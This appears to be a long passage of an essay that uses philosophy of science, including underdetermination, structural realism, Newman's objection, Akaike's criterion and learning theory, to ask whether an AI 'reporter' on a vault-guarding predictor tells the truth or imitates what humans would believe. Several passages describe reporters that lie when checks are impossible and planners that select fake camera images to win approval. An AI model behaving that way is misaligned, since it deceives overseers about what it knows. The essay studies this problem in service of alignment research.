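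Laudan and Leplin also argue that two theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support. The theory of continental drift implies both that every region once had a different climate and that the magnetism of old rocks is out of line with the Earth's present magnetic poles. In the 1950s and 1960s, geologists found strong evidence of the magnetic effect. This supported the drift theory and therefore the claim about climate, which by itself implies nothing about magnetism. Similarly, one of two equivalent hypotheses might have more support because only it follows from a well-supported broader theory. They also give the example of a coin we suspect is biased. Learning that a habitual drunk cut the die for it is relevant, although the bias implies nothing about who made the die.

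How far this argument applies depends on how much the rival theories include. In *Empirical equivalence and underdetermination*, a reply from 2000, Husain Sarkar accuses Leplin of inconsistency for wanting to use only auxiliary assumptions that fit theories already confirmed. The drunk diemaker counts as evidence because, given what else we believe, he is more probable if the coin is biased than if it is fair. But if two complete systems of the world give every observation the same probability, there is no such outside evidence, and by Bayes's rule the odds between them stay at their prior value.

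A reporter is much more like a coin than like a system of the world. We can't tell from its answers in training whether it is honest, but we might be able to tell from how it was made. If engineers trained many similar reporters on questions whose answers they had secretly withheld from the labelers, and most of the reporters turned out to be honest, that would be some evidence that the next one will be too. The evidence would be weaker if the next predictor were much more capable, because the honest reporter's description might then be much longer.

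### Theories on which everything is "as if"

One can also construct a rival to almost any theory. If *T* is a theory about hidden things, its rival *T*\* is the claim that everything observable is exactly as if *T* were true, but the hidden things don't exist. Leplin named this kind of view "surrealism" in 1987, short for "surrogate for realism", and Park reports that the philosopher Timothy Lyons has embraced it. André Kukla has proposed several versions, including one on which the world follows *T* whenever somebody is observing it and other laws the rest of the time.

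Van Fraassen's own position, which he calls constructive empiricism, sounds similar to *T*\*, but it doesn't claim that *T* is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), it holds that accepting a theory means believing only that it is *empirically adequate*, meaning that whatever it implies about observable things is true. Anyone who believes *T* already believes this about *T*, so Laudan and Leplin don't count it as a rival, and neither does Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The claim that *T* is empirically adequate can't be less probable than *T*, since it is true whenever *T* is.

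Most philosophers dislike *T*\*. Laudan and Leplin call it "totally parasitic" on *T* because it offers no explanations of its own. Park similarly argues in *Surrealism Is Not an Alternative to Scientific Realism* that saying a theory succeeds because the world behaves as if it were true only spells out what empirical adequacy means. Stanford points out that the recipe for constructing *T*\* works equally well against any belief, including the belief that there are rocks and trees. If it raises a problem, it is the old one of Descartes's deceiving demon, which is not specific to science.

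Norton's example is a geological theory that the world began in 4004 BC with its fossils already in place. He asks what in the fossils points to 4004 BC rather than 8008 BC or last Tuesday. To specify which fossils the world began with, a proponent has to use the ancient history that ordinary geology describes, and then deny that it happened. Norton calls this "gratuitous impoverishment", and he thinks the fossils surely support the ancient past more than the recent creation.

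I think he is right about which geology to believe, but the fossils alone don't explain why. The bare claim that the world began in 4004 BC doesn't predict any particular fossils, so the ones we find count against it. Once the claim also specifies exactly the same fossils as ordinary geology, it fits them perfectly, and the Bayes factor between the two geologies is 1. The 4004 BC geology is then incredible because its prior is low, and more fossils won't persuade someone who thinks we have no right to such a prior.

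### Using a theory and believing it

Van Fraassen would question the use of simplicity here. As Acuña explains, a constructive empiricist may choose between equivalent theories for pragmatic reasons, but the choice has no bearing on which of them is true. On this view, simplicity is only a reason to use a theory. For example, an astronomer can set the solar system's absolute velocity, *v*, to zero to shorten the calculations without believing that the solar system is really at rest.

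Critics reply that the same caution would undermine beliefs van Fraassen wants to keep. We haven't observed next year's eclipses, so if we shouldn't go beyond the evidence to believe in electrons, it isn't obvious why we should go beyond it to believe predictions about those eclipses. Van Fraassen answers that we need to believe only a theory's observable predictions to get its full benefit. He argues that taking one risk is no reason to take a bigger one, and that it is no principle of knowledge that "one might as well hang for a sheep as a lamb". In *Constructive empiricism*, Norton argues that an absolute skepticism about inductive inference lies behind the view.

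Other positions fall in between. W. V. O. Quine agreed that simplicity is pragmatic but thought it no less rational for that, because in his view following the evidence consists of revising our beliefs by such principles. Norton regards a preference for simple hypotheses as a rough way of using facts we already know about the case. If he is right, simplicity is a good guide only where those facts hold, and for a reporter they would have to be facts about the predictor's concepts and the training process.

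Whoever is right, constructive empiricism doesn't justify settling for a human simulator, because it withholds belief only about unobservable things such as electrons. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if human beings could perceive it with their unaided senses, so a diamond is observable even when it is in a robber's pack and nobody is looking. An empirically adequate account of the vault would therefore have to be right about the diamond, but a human simulator can be wrong about it whenever the screen is misleading.

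Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that theoretical virtues such as simplicity, explanatory power and the ability to make novel predictions usually couldn't break ties between theories, even if virtuous theories were more likely to be true. Realists and their opponents mostly agree that in that case they could. Tulodziecki replies that the virtues would break a tie only if one theory had them and its rivals lacked them, and in serious scientific disputes all the contenders have virtues.

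Her alternative, the Epistemic Labour View, holds that a virtue contributes to knowledge only when it helps a theory achieve a goal of inquiry that scientists are actually pursuing. It can do this without making the theory more likely to be true. Virtues also help separate serious rivals from conspiracy theories, which can fit the evidence if their defenders put in enough effort. Whether virtues break a tie in a given case is an empirical question for the history of science.

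The honest reporter uses what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator may have the shorter description, so each has an advantage. Critics can dismiss Kukla's theories as not worth taking seriously, but the human simulator is a serious rival. A case-by-case approach needs past cases with known outcomes. Historians often have these because later evidence decided which theory won. The owners of a vault would need a record of reporters whose answers somebody eventually checked, including answers about scenes that people couldn't follow at the time.

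### What the copy costs

We can use bits to quantify the complaint that *T*\* is parasitic. Suppose *T* takes 10,000 bits to state. *T*\* has to include all of *T* to predict what we observe, plus, say, 50 bits to deny that the hidden things exist. With equal fit, a simplicity prior favors *T* by 2<sup>50</sup> to 1, or about 10<sup>15</sup> to 1. *T*\* could avoid this extra length only if there were a shorter way to describe the observable facts without the hidden things. But then, as Norton points out, the hidden things were idle and we should already have dropped them from *T*, as with absolute rest.

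The extra 50 bits are open to dispute. If a hypothesis is just a program that outputs observations, then the denial doesn't change the output, and *T* and *T*\* are the same program. An opponent of realism could also say that *T* needs its own clause asserting that the hidden things exist. But *T*\* probably can't be much shorter than *T*, because it contains *T*, so a simplicity prior will either favor *T* or be roughly neutral.

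Neither Norton nor Laudan and Leplin count bits or discuss AI, so applying their point to reporters extends their argument. The extension works well for one kind of dishonest reporter, which translates honestly whenever people could check the answer and otherwise always says that the diamond is safe. It resembles Kukla's world that obeys *T* only while somebody is observing it. This reporter needs the honest reporter's whole dictionary, plus a test for whether people could check, so a simplicity prior favors the reporter that is always honest.

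This argument does not apply to the human simulator, because it contains a human account of the vault instead of the dictionary. When the dictionary is longer than that account, a reporter that lied only when it was safe would be even longer, so a simplicity penalty would rule out that reporter but still choose the simulator.

The simulator works from the predictor's forecasts, which depend on a true account much as *T*\* depends on *T*. But the honest reporter uses the same predictor, so the complexity this adds is the same for both and cancels when they are compared, as the shared world model's did in Hubinger's comparison.

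## From Fresnel to Maxwell: whether knowing the structure is enough

Realists could easily give up Newton's absolute velocity because no prediction depended on it. The ether of nineteenth-century optics is harder to give up. In the early 1820s, the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects and how much it lets through. He pictured light as a vibration in the ether, which he took to be an elastic solid filling all of space. Physicists still use his equations, though they no longer believe this ether exists.

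### One equation with two readings

Suppose a ray of light travels through air, meets a pane of glass at an angle *i* from the perpendicular, and continues through the glass at a smaller angle *r*. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, and leaving aside a minus sign, Fresnel's equation is

$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{\sin(i - r)}{\sin(i + r)},$$

where *I* and *R* are the sizes of the vibration in the incoming and the reflected light. If the ray meets ordinary glass at 45 degrees, *r* is about 28 degrees and the ratio is about 0.30. Brightness is proportional to the square of the vibration, so the glass reflects about 9% of this light.

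For Fresnel, *I* and *R* described the ether's side-to-side motion. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory, published in the 1860s, light is a wave in the electromagnetic field, and *I* and *R* are strengths of the electric field. Maxwell still pictured a mechanical medium behind the field, but later physicists dropped it. The glass reflects 9% of the light under either interpretation.

The two theories agree about reflection, but Maxwell's also predicts radio waves, which Heinrich Hertz produced in the late 1880s. An elastic solid ether would normally carry compression waves as well as sideways ones, and nobody has found compression waves in light. The evidence eventually favored the field, but in the 1820s simplicity would probably have favored the ether, because physicists already knew how strings and springs vibrate. They could describe light as another mechanical vibration, whereas a field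 without matter would have needed new laws.

### Believing the equations without the ether

The best-known argument for scientific realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories that scientists have since abandoned, including the ether theory. If those theories succeeded without being right about what exists, current theories could too.

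Some realists answer that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. The philosopher John Worrall objected that Fresnel described a solid and the field is nothing like one, so his description was badly wrong whatever the word referred to. In 1989 Worrall proposed *structural realism*, the view that successful theories are right about the structure of relations in the world, not the nature of the things related. Fresnel correctly described how the reflected vibration depends on the angles, though he was wrong about what vibrates. On this view, his success is no miracle, and the loss of the ether is no reason to expect that our own equations will be abandoned too.

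The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) gives a more surprising example. Before Lavoisier, chemists thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. But they correctly grouped burning with breathing and the calcination of metals, and recognized smelting ore as the reverse process. Lavoisier's chemistry kept those relations.

Fresnel's equations survived unchanged, but more often the old equations survive only as an approximation, as when quantum mechanics gives nearly the classical answers for large numbers of particles. Stemeroff (2022) points out that unless shared structure is a sign that both theories represent the same reality, someone could attribute its survival to mere convenience in scientific practice. Physicists may keep an equation because it works and everyone knows how to use it.

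Structural realism is also a reply to underdetermination, since a structural realist sees no real difference between theories that agree on all possible observations. In *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, Worrall separately considers rival theories that agree only on the existing data. He grants that anyone can construct such a rival, but denies that the data support it equally well.

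Worrall didn't make clear whether things have natures we can't know or there is only structure. James Ladyman argued in 1998 for the stronger view, ontic structural realism, on which structure comes first in the world itself and not only in our knowledge. He thought that limiting our beliefs to structure did little to solve the problem of abandoned theories, since a theory restated in structural terms still refers to the same entities. In his view, theories succeed because they represent what would happen under various conditions. Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, and his explanation still holds in general relativity, although physicists have replaced his account of gravity.

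*Metaphysical underdetermination* (French 2011) examines another motive for the stronger view. The physics may leave open what kind of objects there are, and French recommends concentrating on the structure that the competing accounts share.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell had defended an extreme version of the idea in 1927, holding that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave us knowing almost nothing about that world.

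Newman first defines when two systems have the same structure. If we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever those people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, because we can pair people with dots so that two people know each other exactly when their dots are joined. It doesn't matter that dots are nothing like people and a line is nothing like acquaintance.

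Suppose we know only that some relation links one of four things to each of the other three and links no other pair. If the four things are a spoon, a cat, a planet and a teapot, we can pair the spoon with each of the others, and these three pairs form a set. Russell had defined a relation as a set of pairs, so this set is a relation, and it has the required structure. We could do the same with any four things, so all we know is that there are four of them.

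The choice of pattern doesn't matter. Four things form six pairs, and a relation can include or exclude each pair, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 different relations, which cover every pattern of links that four things could have. The same holds for any number of things, so "there is a relation that gives the world structure *W*" is true of any world with the right number of objects. Newman concludes that structure is informative only when we know which relation it belongs to.

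Worrall's version may seem safer, since Fresnel's equation connects the unknown vibration to brightness, which people can measure. In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued that this helps very little. They considered what remains of a theory when we replace each theoretical term with "there is something that". The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If a theory with observational terms *O* and theoretical terms *T* is Π(*O*, *T*), its Ramsey sentence is

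$$\exists t\; \Pi(O, t).$$

The Ramsey sentence for the reflected light would be roughly "There is some quantity whose square is proportional to brightness, and its reflected and incoming sizes are in the ratio sin(*i* − *r*) to sin(*i* + *r*)." But the square root of the brightness is such a quantity, so the sentence is true whenever Fresnel's predictions about brightness are, even if nothing vibrates. Demopoulos and Friedman's general result is that if a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observations is true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, as long as there are enough objects. Someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence therefore believes little more than van Fraassen's constructive empiricist does.

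### What the replies assume

Newman anticipated the most natural reply, that an arbitrary set of pairs isn't a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the pairs it holds between. He then named four objects *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and linked *a* to each of the others. Having names from different alphabets is a real relation that links the same pairs. It is trivial but not fictitious, so the defender has to say that only important relations count. Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations among things nobody perceives when we know only which things the relations link.

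Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi revived this reply in 2006, restricting the claim to relations that are natural or causally significant. That would exclude the square root of the brightness, which is only a way of rewriting a measurement and doesn't make anything happen in the glass. The restriction assumes that some relations are natural whatever we think of them, and that we have reason to believe our theories describe those. It also needs the premise, which Newman had already asked for, that the natural relations don't themselves produce every possible structure. Demopoulos objected that theories can contain significant claims about unnatural relations too.

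Melia and Saatsi also suggested keeping words such as "extended", which apply to both visible and invisible things, instead of replacing them with "there is something that". This assumes we know what such words mean when we apply them to invisible things. Demopoulos replied that even then the sentence adds to the theory's observational content only a claim about how many objects there are.

Ladyman avoids the objection by denying that a relation is a set of pairs. Fresnel's equation also covers rays that nobody will ever shine, and a list of actual cases leaves those out. His view therefore requires facts about what would have happened, which many empiricists reject. Worrall and Elie Zahar instead accept that the Ramsey sentence captures only empirical content, and argue that this is enough for a form of realism. Votsis argues in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that structural claims could be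 trivial in Newman's sense and still be informative.

Newman's own remedy was to accept that we directly understand one relation between unperceived events, roughly that of happening next to each other. Our knowledge of the world is then no longer purely structural, and he admitted that someone could ask why we shouldn't directly know other things too. His may be the most honest of these replies, because he states openly what has to come from outside the structure.

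A structural realist can accept not knowing what vibrates in a ray of light, but the owners of the SmartVault have asked about a particular diamond. If they learn that something in the predictor has the structure of a diamond on a pedestal, they still need to know whether it represents their diamond. Newman's objection suggests that they might find that structure in almost any predictor if they were free to choose how to interpret it.

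### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Researchers who study neural networks face the same difficulty. They often want to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, and one way to test this is *causal abstraction*. They match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network, then change that part and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if they changed the matching variable.

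The match usually requires an alignment map, a function that recodes the numbers in a layer of the network as a new set of numbers without losing information. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes along which they read the layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under some fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, and each must produce a different pattern of activity in every layer. Every layer must be able to produce every output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

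The condition that different inputs leave different patterns plays much the same role as Newman's condition that there be enough objects. If every input leaves its own pattern, a powerful enough map can identify the input from its pattern, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and put that value wherever the match requires it, even if the network never computed the variable.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name. To test a match, the researchers run the model on one sentence and replace the part of its activity that supposedly holds this variable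 with the same part from a run on another sentence. They then check whether the model gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their parameters were still random. In the largest model, a map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model began to perform the task only around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that can do the task. An untrained network has no information about gifts, so the map must have supplied most of the ability to do the task.

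Linear maps did much less well on the untrained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned. That suggests they reflect what the model does, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Other researchers have found strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a strict limit on the map may hide what is there, but without a limit researchers can find anything. They know of no principled way to choose a point in between.

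Allowing only linear maps resembles the reply that only natural relations count, but it is better justified. Newman could see no way to rank relations among things that nobody perceives. In a neural network, people can inspect every number, and they know that each layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The next layer can therefore use a linearly stored concept directly, which is some reason to take linear maps more seriously than others.

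Another check is to try the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. If the map had captured how the model represents who gives what to whom, changing the names shouldn't have mattered much. Their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so success on unseen data is good evidence only if the data differ enough from the training set.

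A reporter also maps a network's activity to something, in this case answers in English. If engineers don't limit its complexity, it can do its own reasoning and use the predictor only as a record of the input. A human simulator works in much this way. It answers every training question correctly, but that doesn't show that the predictor's own representation of the diamond contributed to the answers.

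A penalty on the reporter's complexity therefore limits how much of the answer the reporter can make up, as well as helping to choose between reporters that fit the data. But it would also count against a correct map that happened to be complicated, such as the long dictionaries that worry Christiano and colleagues.

### If capable models converge

Some researchers hope that the correct map will turn out to be simple. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared model of reality. They compared networks by which inputs each one represents as similar. More capable language models tended to agree more closely with vision models, even though one kind learns from text and the other from pictures. They explain this partly by arguing that large networks are biased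 toward simple solutions, and that few simple solutions fit a wide range of data. If they are right, a preference for simplicity leads networks toward the truth about the world.

Newman's objection doesn't make this finding trivial, because the researchers fix the inputs and the measure of similarity in advance. They are therefore studying the structure of a definite relation, and two networks could easily have differed in that structure.

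John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has a related theory about *natural latents*, which are summaries that different minds should share. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 2,000 times. Once we know the bias, seeing the first thousand flips doesn't help us predict the second thousand. We can also estimate the bias from either half alone, usually to within about three percentage points. Like the bias, a natural latent is a variable that, at least approximately, accounts for what the parts of a system have in common and can be recovered from any one of them. Two agents who make the same predictions with different internal models can then translate the variable from one model to the other. If "diamond" were a natural latent, an ontology mismatch might matter much less.

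The mathematics doesn't settle how much of the world has summaries like this. The claim that most important concepts do is close to what philosophers call convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories approach the truth about a world independent of us. It therefore also faces the problem of the ether. Even for a gas, a favorite example of a system with natural summaries, physicists who calculate entropy by counting possible states must first choose how finely to divide those states, and the result depends on that choice.

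Networks may also converge for a more ordinary reason. Today's networks are trained mostly on human writing and on pictures taken by human cameras, so they may agree because they were trained on the same records. Stemeroff had a similar worry about surviving equations, that the agreement might come from the habits of the people doing the work. This possibility considerably weakens the argument from convergence for a metaphysician. It partly helps the owners of a vault, since a predictor that has absorbed human concepts needs only a short dictionary. But the predictor also learns from those records how people reason and where they go wrong, which makes a human simulator short as well.

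The vault's worst scenes also fit badly with natural latents. When a diamond is on its pedestal, we can recover that fact from any camera pointed at it. If a robber feeds the same false picture to all the cameras, we can recover only the false picture from any one of them. The theft may have left traces in only a few places, and a variable we can recover from only a few places doesn't meet Wentworth's second condition.

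Even complete convergence wouldn't supply the dictionary. Newman describes a group of four people in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. The map of this group is a square with a dot at each corner. There are eight ways to match the people to the corners so that acquaintances are always neighbors, and the map alone doesn't determine which is right. If someone tells us which corner is A, two ways remain, and if they also tell us which is B, only one does. In the vault, the training labels would have to supply this information, but they fit both what people would conclude and where the diamond is equally well.

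Convergence would therefore be evidence that capable predictors contain a truthful representation of the diamond, perhaps one that is easy to find, but not that a reporter uses it. Researchers could test whether it does by taking a scene in which the diamond is safe and replacing the predictor's representation of the diamond's location with the one from a theft, while leaving the forecast video unchanged. An honest reporter would switch from "yes" to "no", while a human simulator would keep answering "yes". But researchers would first have to find the predictor's representation of the diamond, and with a powerful enough map they might seem to find one even in a network that had learned nothing.

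## Curves through the same data: what simplicity is proved to do

A flexible enough curve can fit random errors, much as a flexible enough map can be used to match an algorithm to a random network. Suppose someone measures a quantity *y* at each whole number *x* from 1 to 10. The true relation is a straight line, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A straight line has two adjustable parameters, its slope and its height, and even the best line will miss most of the points a little. A polynomial of degree nine has ten adjustable parameters, and one such polynomial goes exactly through all ten points.

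The polynomial fits better because it also fits the errors, which is known as *overfitting*. New measurements will have different errors, so fitting the old errors makes the polynomial's predictions worse. If we extend both curves to *x* = 11, the line typically misses the true value by about 0.7 and the polynomial by about 430. Calculating the polynomial's value at 11 involves multiplying one of the ten measurements, and therefore its error, by 252.

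In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, Forster and Sober (1994) used a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 to argue that data can help us choose the shape of a curve. Philosophers had traditionally held that data can't guide this choice, so it must rest on simplicity, prior probabilities or a background theory.

### Akaike's estimate

Akaike's method compares families of curves, such as all straight lines or all polynomials of degree nine. For each family, find the curve that makes the data most probable, and call that probability *L*. If the family has *k* adjustable parameters, its score is

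$$\log L - k.$$

Akaike showed that, for a large data set, this score is an unbiased estimate of how well the family will predict new data from the same source, apart from constants that don't affect the comparison.

In the example, if the errors follow a bell curve of known width, log *L* is a constant minus half the sum of the squared misses. Each added parameter typically reduces that sum by about one measurement's worth of error, so if a family with *k* parameters contains the true curve, the sum is about 10 − *k*. Here are the typical figures, without the constant.

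| Family | Parameters | Squared misses on the ten points | Log *L* | Score | Squared misses on ten new measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | 8 | −4 | −6 | 12 |
| Degree-nine polynomials | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 20 |

The line has the better score by 4. The last column shows why the penalty is exactly one per parameter. If someone repeats the measurements at the same ten values of *x*, the new errors contribute 10 to each total, and the old errors that the curve absorbed contribute *k* more. Halving the totals, 12 and 20, gives 6 and 10, which are the two scores with the sign changed. Each parameter improves the fit to the old data by half a unit and worsens the fit to new data by half a unit, so the fit to the old data overstates the fit to new data by one unit per parameter.

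The family with fewer parameters doesn't always score higher. If the true relation were a parabola and the best line had squared misses totaling 30, the line would score −15 − 2 = −17. Parabolas, with three parameters, would typically leave squared misses totaling 7 and get a higher score of −3.5 − 3 = −6.5.

Sober takes Akaike's result to show that simplicity is relevant to predictive accuracy. Belot, in *Sober as a Judge*, objects that cross-validation does equally well without counting parameters. Cross-validation leaves out one measurement, fits each family to the rest, checks how badly it predicts the missing one, and repeats this for every measurement. For a wide class of problems, it chooses the same family as Akaike's score once there are enough data. If the success of Akaike's score shows that the number of parameters matters, the equal success of cross-validation should show that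 it doesn't.

Belot compares this to estimating a coin's bias. The usual method is to guess the proportion of heads so far. An odd alternative is to ignore every toss whose number is prime (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and guess the proportion of heads among the rest. If the first five tosses are heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, the first method gives 40% and the second gives 100%. Both are practically certain to reach the right answer in the long run, but only the second depends on the order of the tosses. Success in the long run therefore doesn't show whether order matters. Belot's verdict on simplicity is "not proven". The objection weakens the claim that we need to count parameters, but not the advice to avoid overfitting, which cross-validation detects more directly.

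### The same source

Akaike's theorem is about predictive accuracy, not truth, and a false family can predict better than a true one. Suppose the true relation is a parabola with so slight a bend that a straight line's squared misses on ten new measurements total 12.5, with only 0.5 due to the bend. The family of parabolas includes the true curve, but its third parameter raises its total to 13. With so few data, the line is the better choice for prediction, even for someone who knows it is false.

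The guarantee also covers only new data from the same source, which in the example means more measurements between 1 and 10. The line also did well at 11, but only because the true relation was still a straight line there. If *x* were the weight hanging from a spring and the spring gave way at 11, the line would be badly wrong, and we could not have predicted that from its score.

For the two reporters, the source is the set of scenes that people can label correctly. Both reporters are always right about these scenes, so they have the same predictive accuracy, and since neither has adjustable parameters, they also have the same score. Engineers could instead compare families of reporters, say honest ones with 300 adjustable parameters and human simulators with 200. The simulators would score higher by 100, which is an advantage of 0.0001 per scene over a million training scenes. That advantage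 concerns only scenes where people could have checked the answer. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either reporter when a robber feeds the camera a flawless false picture.

Overfitting also depends on random errors, which correct labels don't have. Predictable labeling mistakes aren't random, so Akaike's score, like description length, would favor a human simulator that reproduces them.

### Small sets of classifiers

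Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, reconstructs another defense of simplicity, from statistical learning theory, a standard mathematical framework for machine learning. It concerns classifiers, which are rules that answer yes or no, and it measures the simplicity of a whole set of classifiers by the set's *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of cases for which the set can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, the set of all rules of the form "yes if the number is above *t*" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single number, some rule gives yes and another gives no, but for two numbers, no rule gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger. A set's VC dimension needn't match its number of parameters, since a family of sine curves with one adjustable parameter has infinite VC dimension.

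If a set has a finite VC dimension *d*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error rate of every classifier in it on *m* training cases is close to its error rate on new cases. The difference is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \log \delta}{m}}.$$

With *δ* = 0.05 and 130,000 training cases, the square root is about 0.01 for *d* = 10 and 0.09 for *d* = 1,000. No such guarantee exists for a set of infinite VC dimension. Anyone who wants training results to be a reliable guide to new cases therefore has a reason to start with a simple set, whether or not the truth is simple. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument.

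A small set of very complicated classifiers has as good a guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones, and the argument gives no reason to prefer simpler classifiers within a set. It also doesn't show that the set contains a good classifier, so prior knowledge has to guide the choice of set.

Suppose engineers somehow narrowed the candidates to two, the honest reporter and the human simulator. The two disagree about some scenes, so this set has VC dimension 1, which gives a very strong guarantee. A reporter that makes no errors in training will probably make very few on new scenes of the same kind, and this is true of both candidates.

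"Of the same kind" means that the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training cases. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, whose objections Sterkenburg reports, points out that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution. In the vault this happens by design, because the system searches for plans that will get approval. Suppose one possible plan in a million ends in a flawless fake. A human simulator would be wrong about almost no plans in a random sample. But a search through ten million plans would find about ten that end in a flawless fake, and it might well select them, because a fake picture can look better than a real one.

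In a sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) extends the argument to sets too rich for the original guarantee. The method divides a rich set into a sequence of simpler ones and adds a penalty to each classifier's training error that grows with the VC dimension of its set. Penalties on a reporter's complexity work similarly. But somebody has to choose the sequence, and a different sequence would favor different classifiers. This seems to support Norton's view that a preference for simplicity is only a stand-in for facts about the case. Sterkenburg replies that a learner with a rich set needs some such preference to get the guarantee at all, whatever the facts are. The preference is then a strategy, and the statistician Peter Grünwald calls strategies "clever" or "stupid" rather than true or false.

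That is a good answer for someone who needs a general method of learning. But whether the method favors honest reporters depends on the sequence. Engineers could put honest reporters in an early set or a late one, and the method's guarantee would have the same form.

### The fewest changes of mind

Kelly wants to show that simplicity helps us find the true theory, not just predict well. He takes methods that are sure to reach the truth eventually and compares how often people using them change their minds on the way. The simplest case is an old question about whether bread will always nourish us. Someone who believes it will, and gives up this belief only if a loaf fails to, reaches the truth either way after at most one change of mind.

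Another person starts by believing that some loaf will fail to nourish. If bread always nourishes, they have to switch to "always" at some point to reach the truth. But a loaf could still fail the day after they switch, and they would have to switch back, changing their mind twice when once would have been enough.

Suppose that measurements of a curve keep getting more precise, so any bend will show up eventually, however small. If the true curve has degree three, someone who always believes the lowest degree that fits might go from one to two to three, changing their mind twice. Someone who starts at three while the data still look straight can be forced down to one, because the curve might really be a line, and then back up through two to three. They change their mind three times, even though their first guess was right.

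*Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012) applies the idea to inferring causes from statistics. As data accumulate, any method that is sure to find the truth may have to reverse its conclusions repeatedly, but methods that systematically prefer simpler models minimize these reversals. By the same principle, one should wait for more data when two models are equally simple. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that neural networks are themselves biased toward simple functions. It also reports Kelly's claim that minimizing reversals may be the only justification of Occam's razor that isn't circular.

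This argument doesn't assume that the world is simple, so it isn't circular. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the simplest theory is probably true, or even close to the truth, at any given time. It does assume that the true theory is among those under consideration. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) states a similar condition for methods that eventually stop making wrong predictions, and adds that the preference such a method uses need not be for simplicity.

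Above all, Kelly's argument depends on later evidence exposing a wrong choice. If the owners of the vault open it once a year, they can trust the reporter until they catch it in an error. If robbers keep using fakes, the owners will eventually catch a human simulator, so they would change their minds about it at most once. But they would find out only after the diamond was gone, and Kelly's argument leaves out that loss because it considers only how many times they change their minds.

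If people can never check the scenes where the reporters differ, the argument doesn't apply. The owners would see the same evidence whether their reporter was honest or a simulator, so any method would reach the same conclusions in both cases and be wrong in one of them. The argument is about the efficiency of methods that are sure to reach the truth, and here no such method exists. An owner who always believes the reporter is honest never changes their mind, but may be wrong forever.

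### Where more evidence doesn't help

Belot (2022), in *Gravity and GRACE*, draws a similar distinction between two strengths of underdetermination. In the regular kind, any finite amount of data is compatible with several hypotheses, but some method is sure to approach the truth as the data accumulate, as when we estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses. In the extra-strength kind, no such method exists. For example, tossing a coin forever won't reveal which country minted it.

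Physics has more serious examples. A solid ball and a hollow shell of the same size and mass have the same gravity everywhere outside them, so no measurement of gravity from outside can distinguish them. We can dig into the Earth to check, but not into a newly formed neutron star, and we can't visit the parts of the universe from which no signal will ever reach us.

Belot suspects that the problem extends to science as a whole, which tries to infer what the unobserved world is like from all the observations anyone will ever make. Smaller problems of this form, especially complicated ones, often have no unique solution, so it would be surprising if the largest one did. On this view, we shouldn't expect scientific method to lead to the truth about every question it addresses, even with unlimited evidence.

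Like Laudan and Leplin, many realists think evidence can favor one of two empirically equivalent theories. Simplicity might make the difference. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes Richard Swinburne, who considers it "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle that simplicity is evidence for truth". The paper objects that Swinburne is no more precise than Occam was about what simplicity means.

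Belot's reply uses Bayes's rule. Suppose that theories come in empirically equivalent pairs, and that a realist gives the simpler member of each pair three times the prior probability of the other. Evidence can shift probability from one pair to another, but the odds within each pair stay at 3 to 1. The claim that the true theory is the simpler one of its pair therefore remains three times as probable as its opposite, whatever anyone observes. The realist admits that the claim could be false but can't imagine any evidence that would count against it. Belot grants that all learning needs some initial bias, but evidence can usually correct it.

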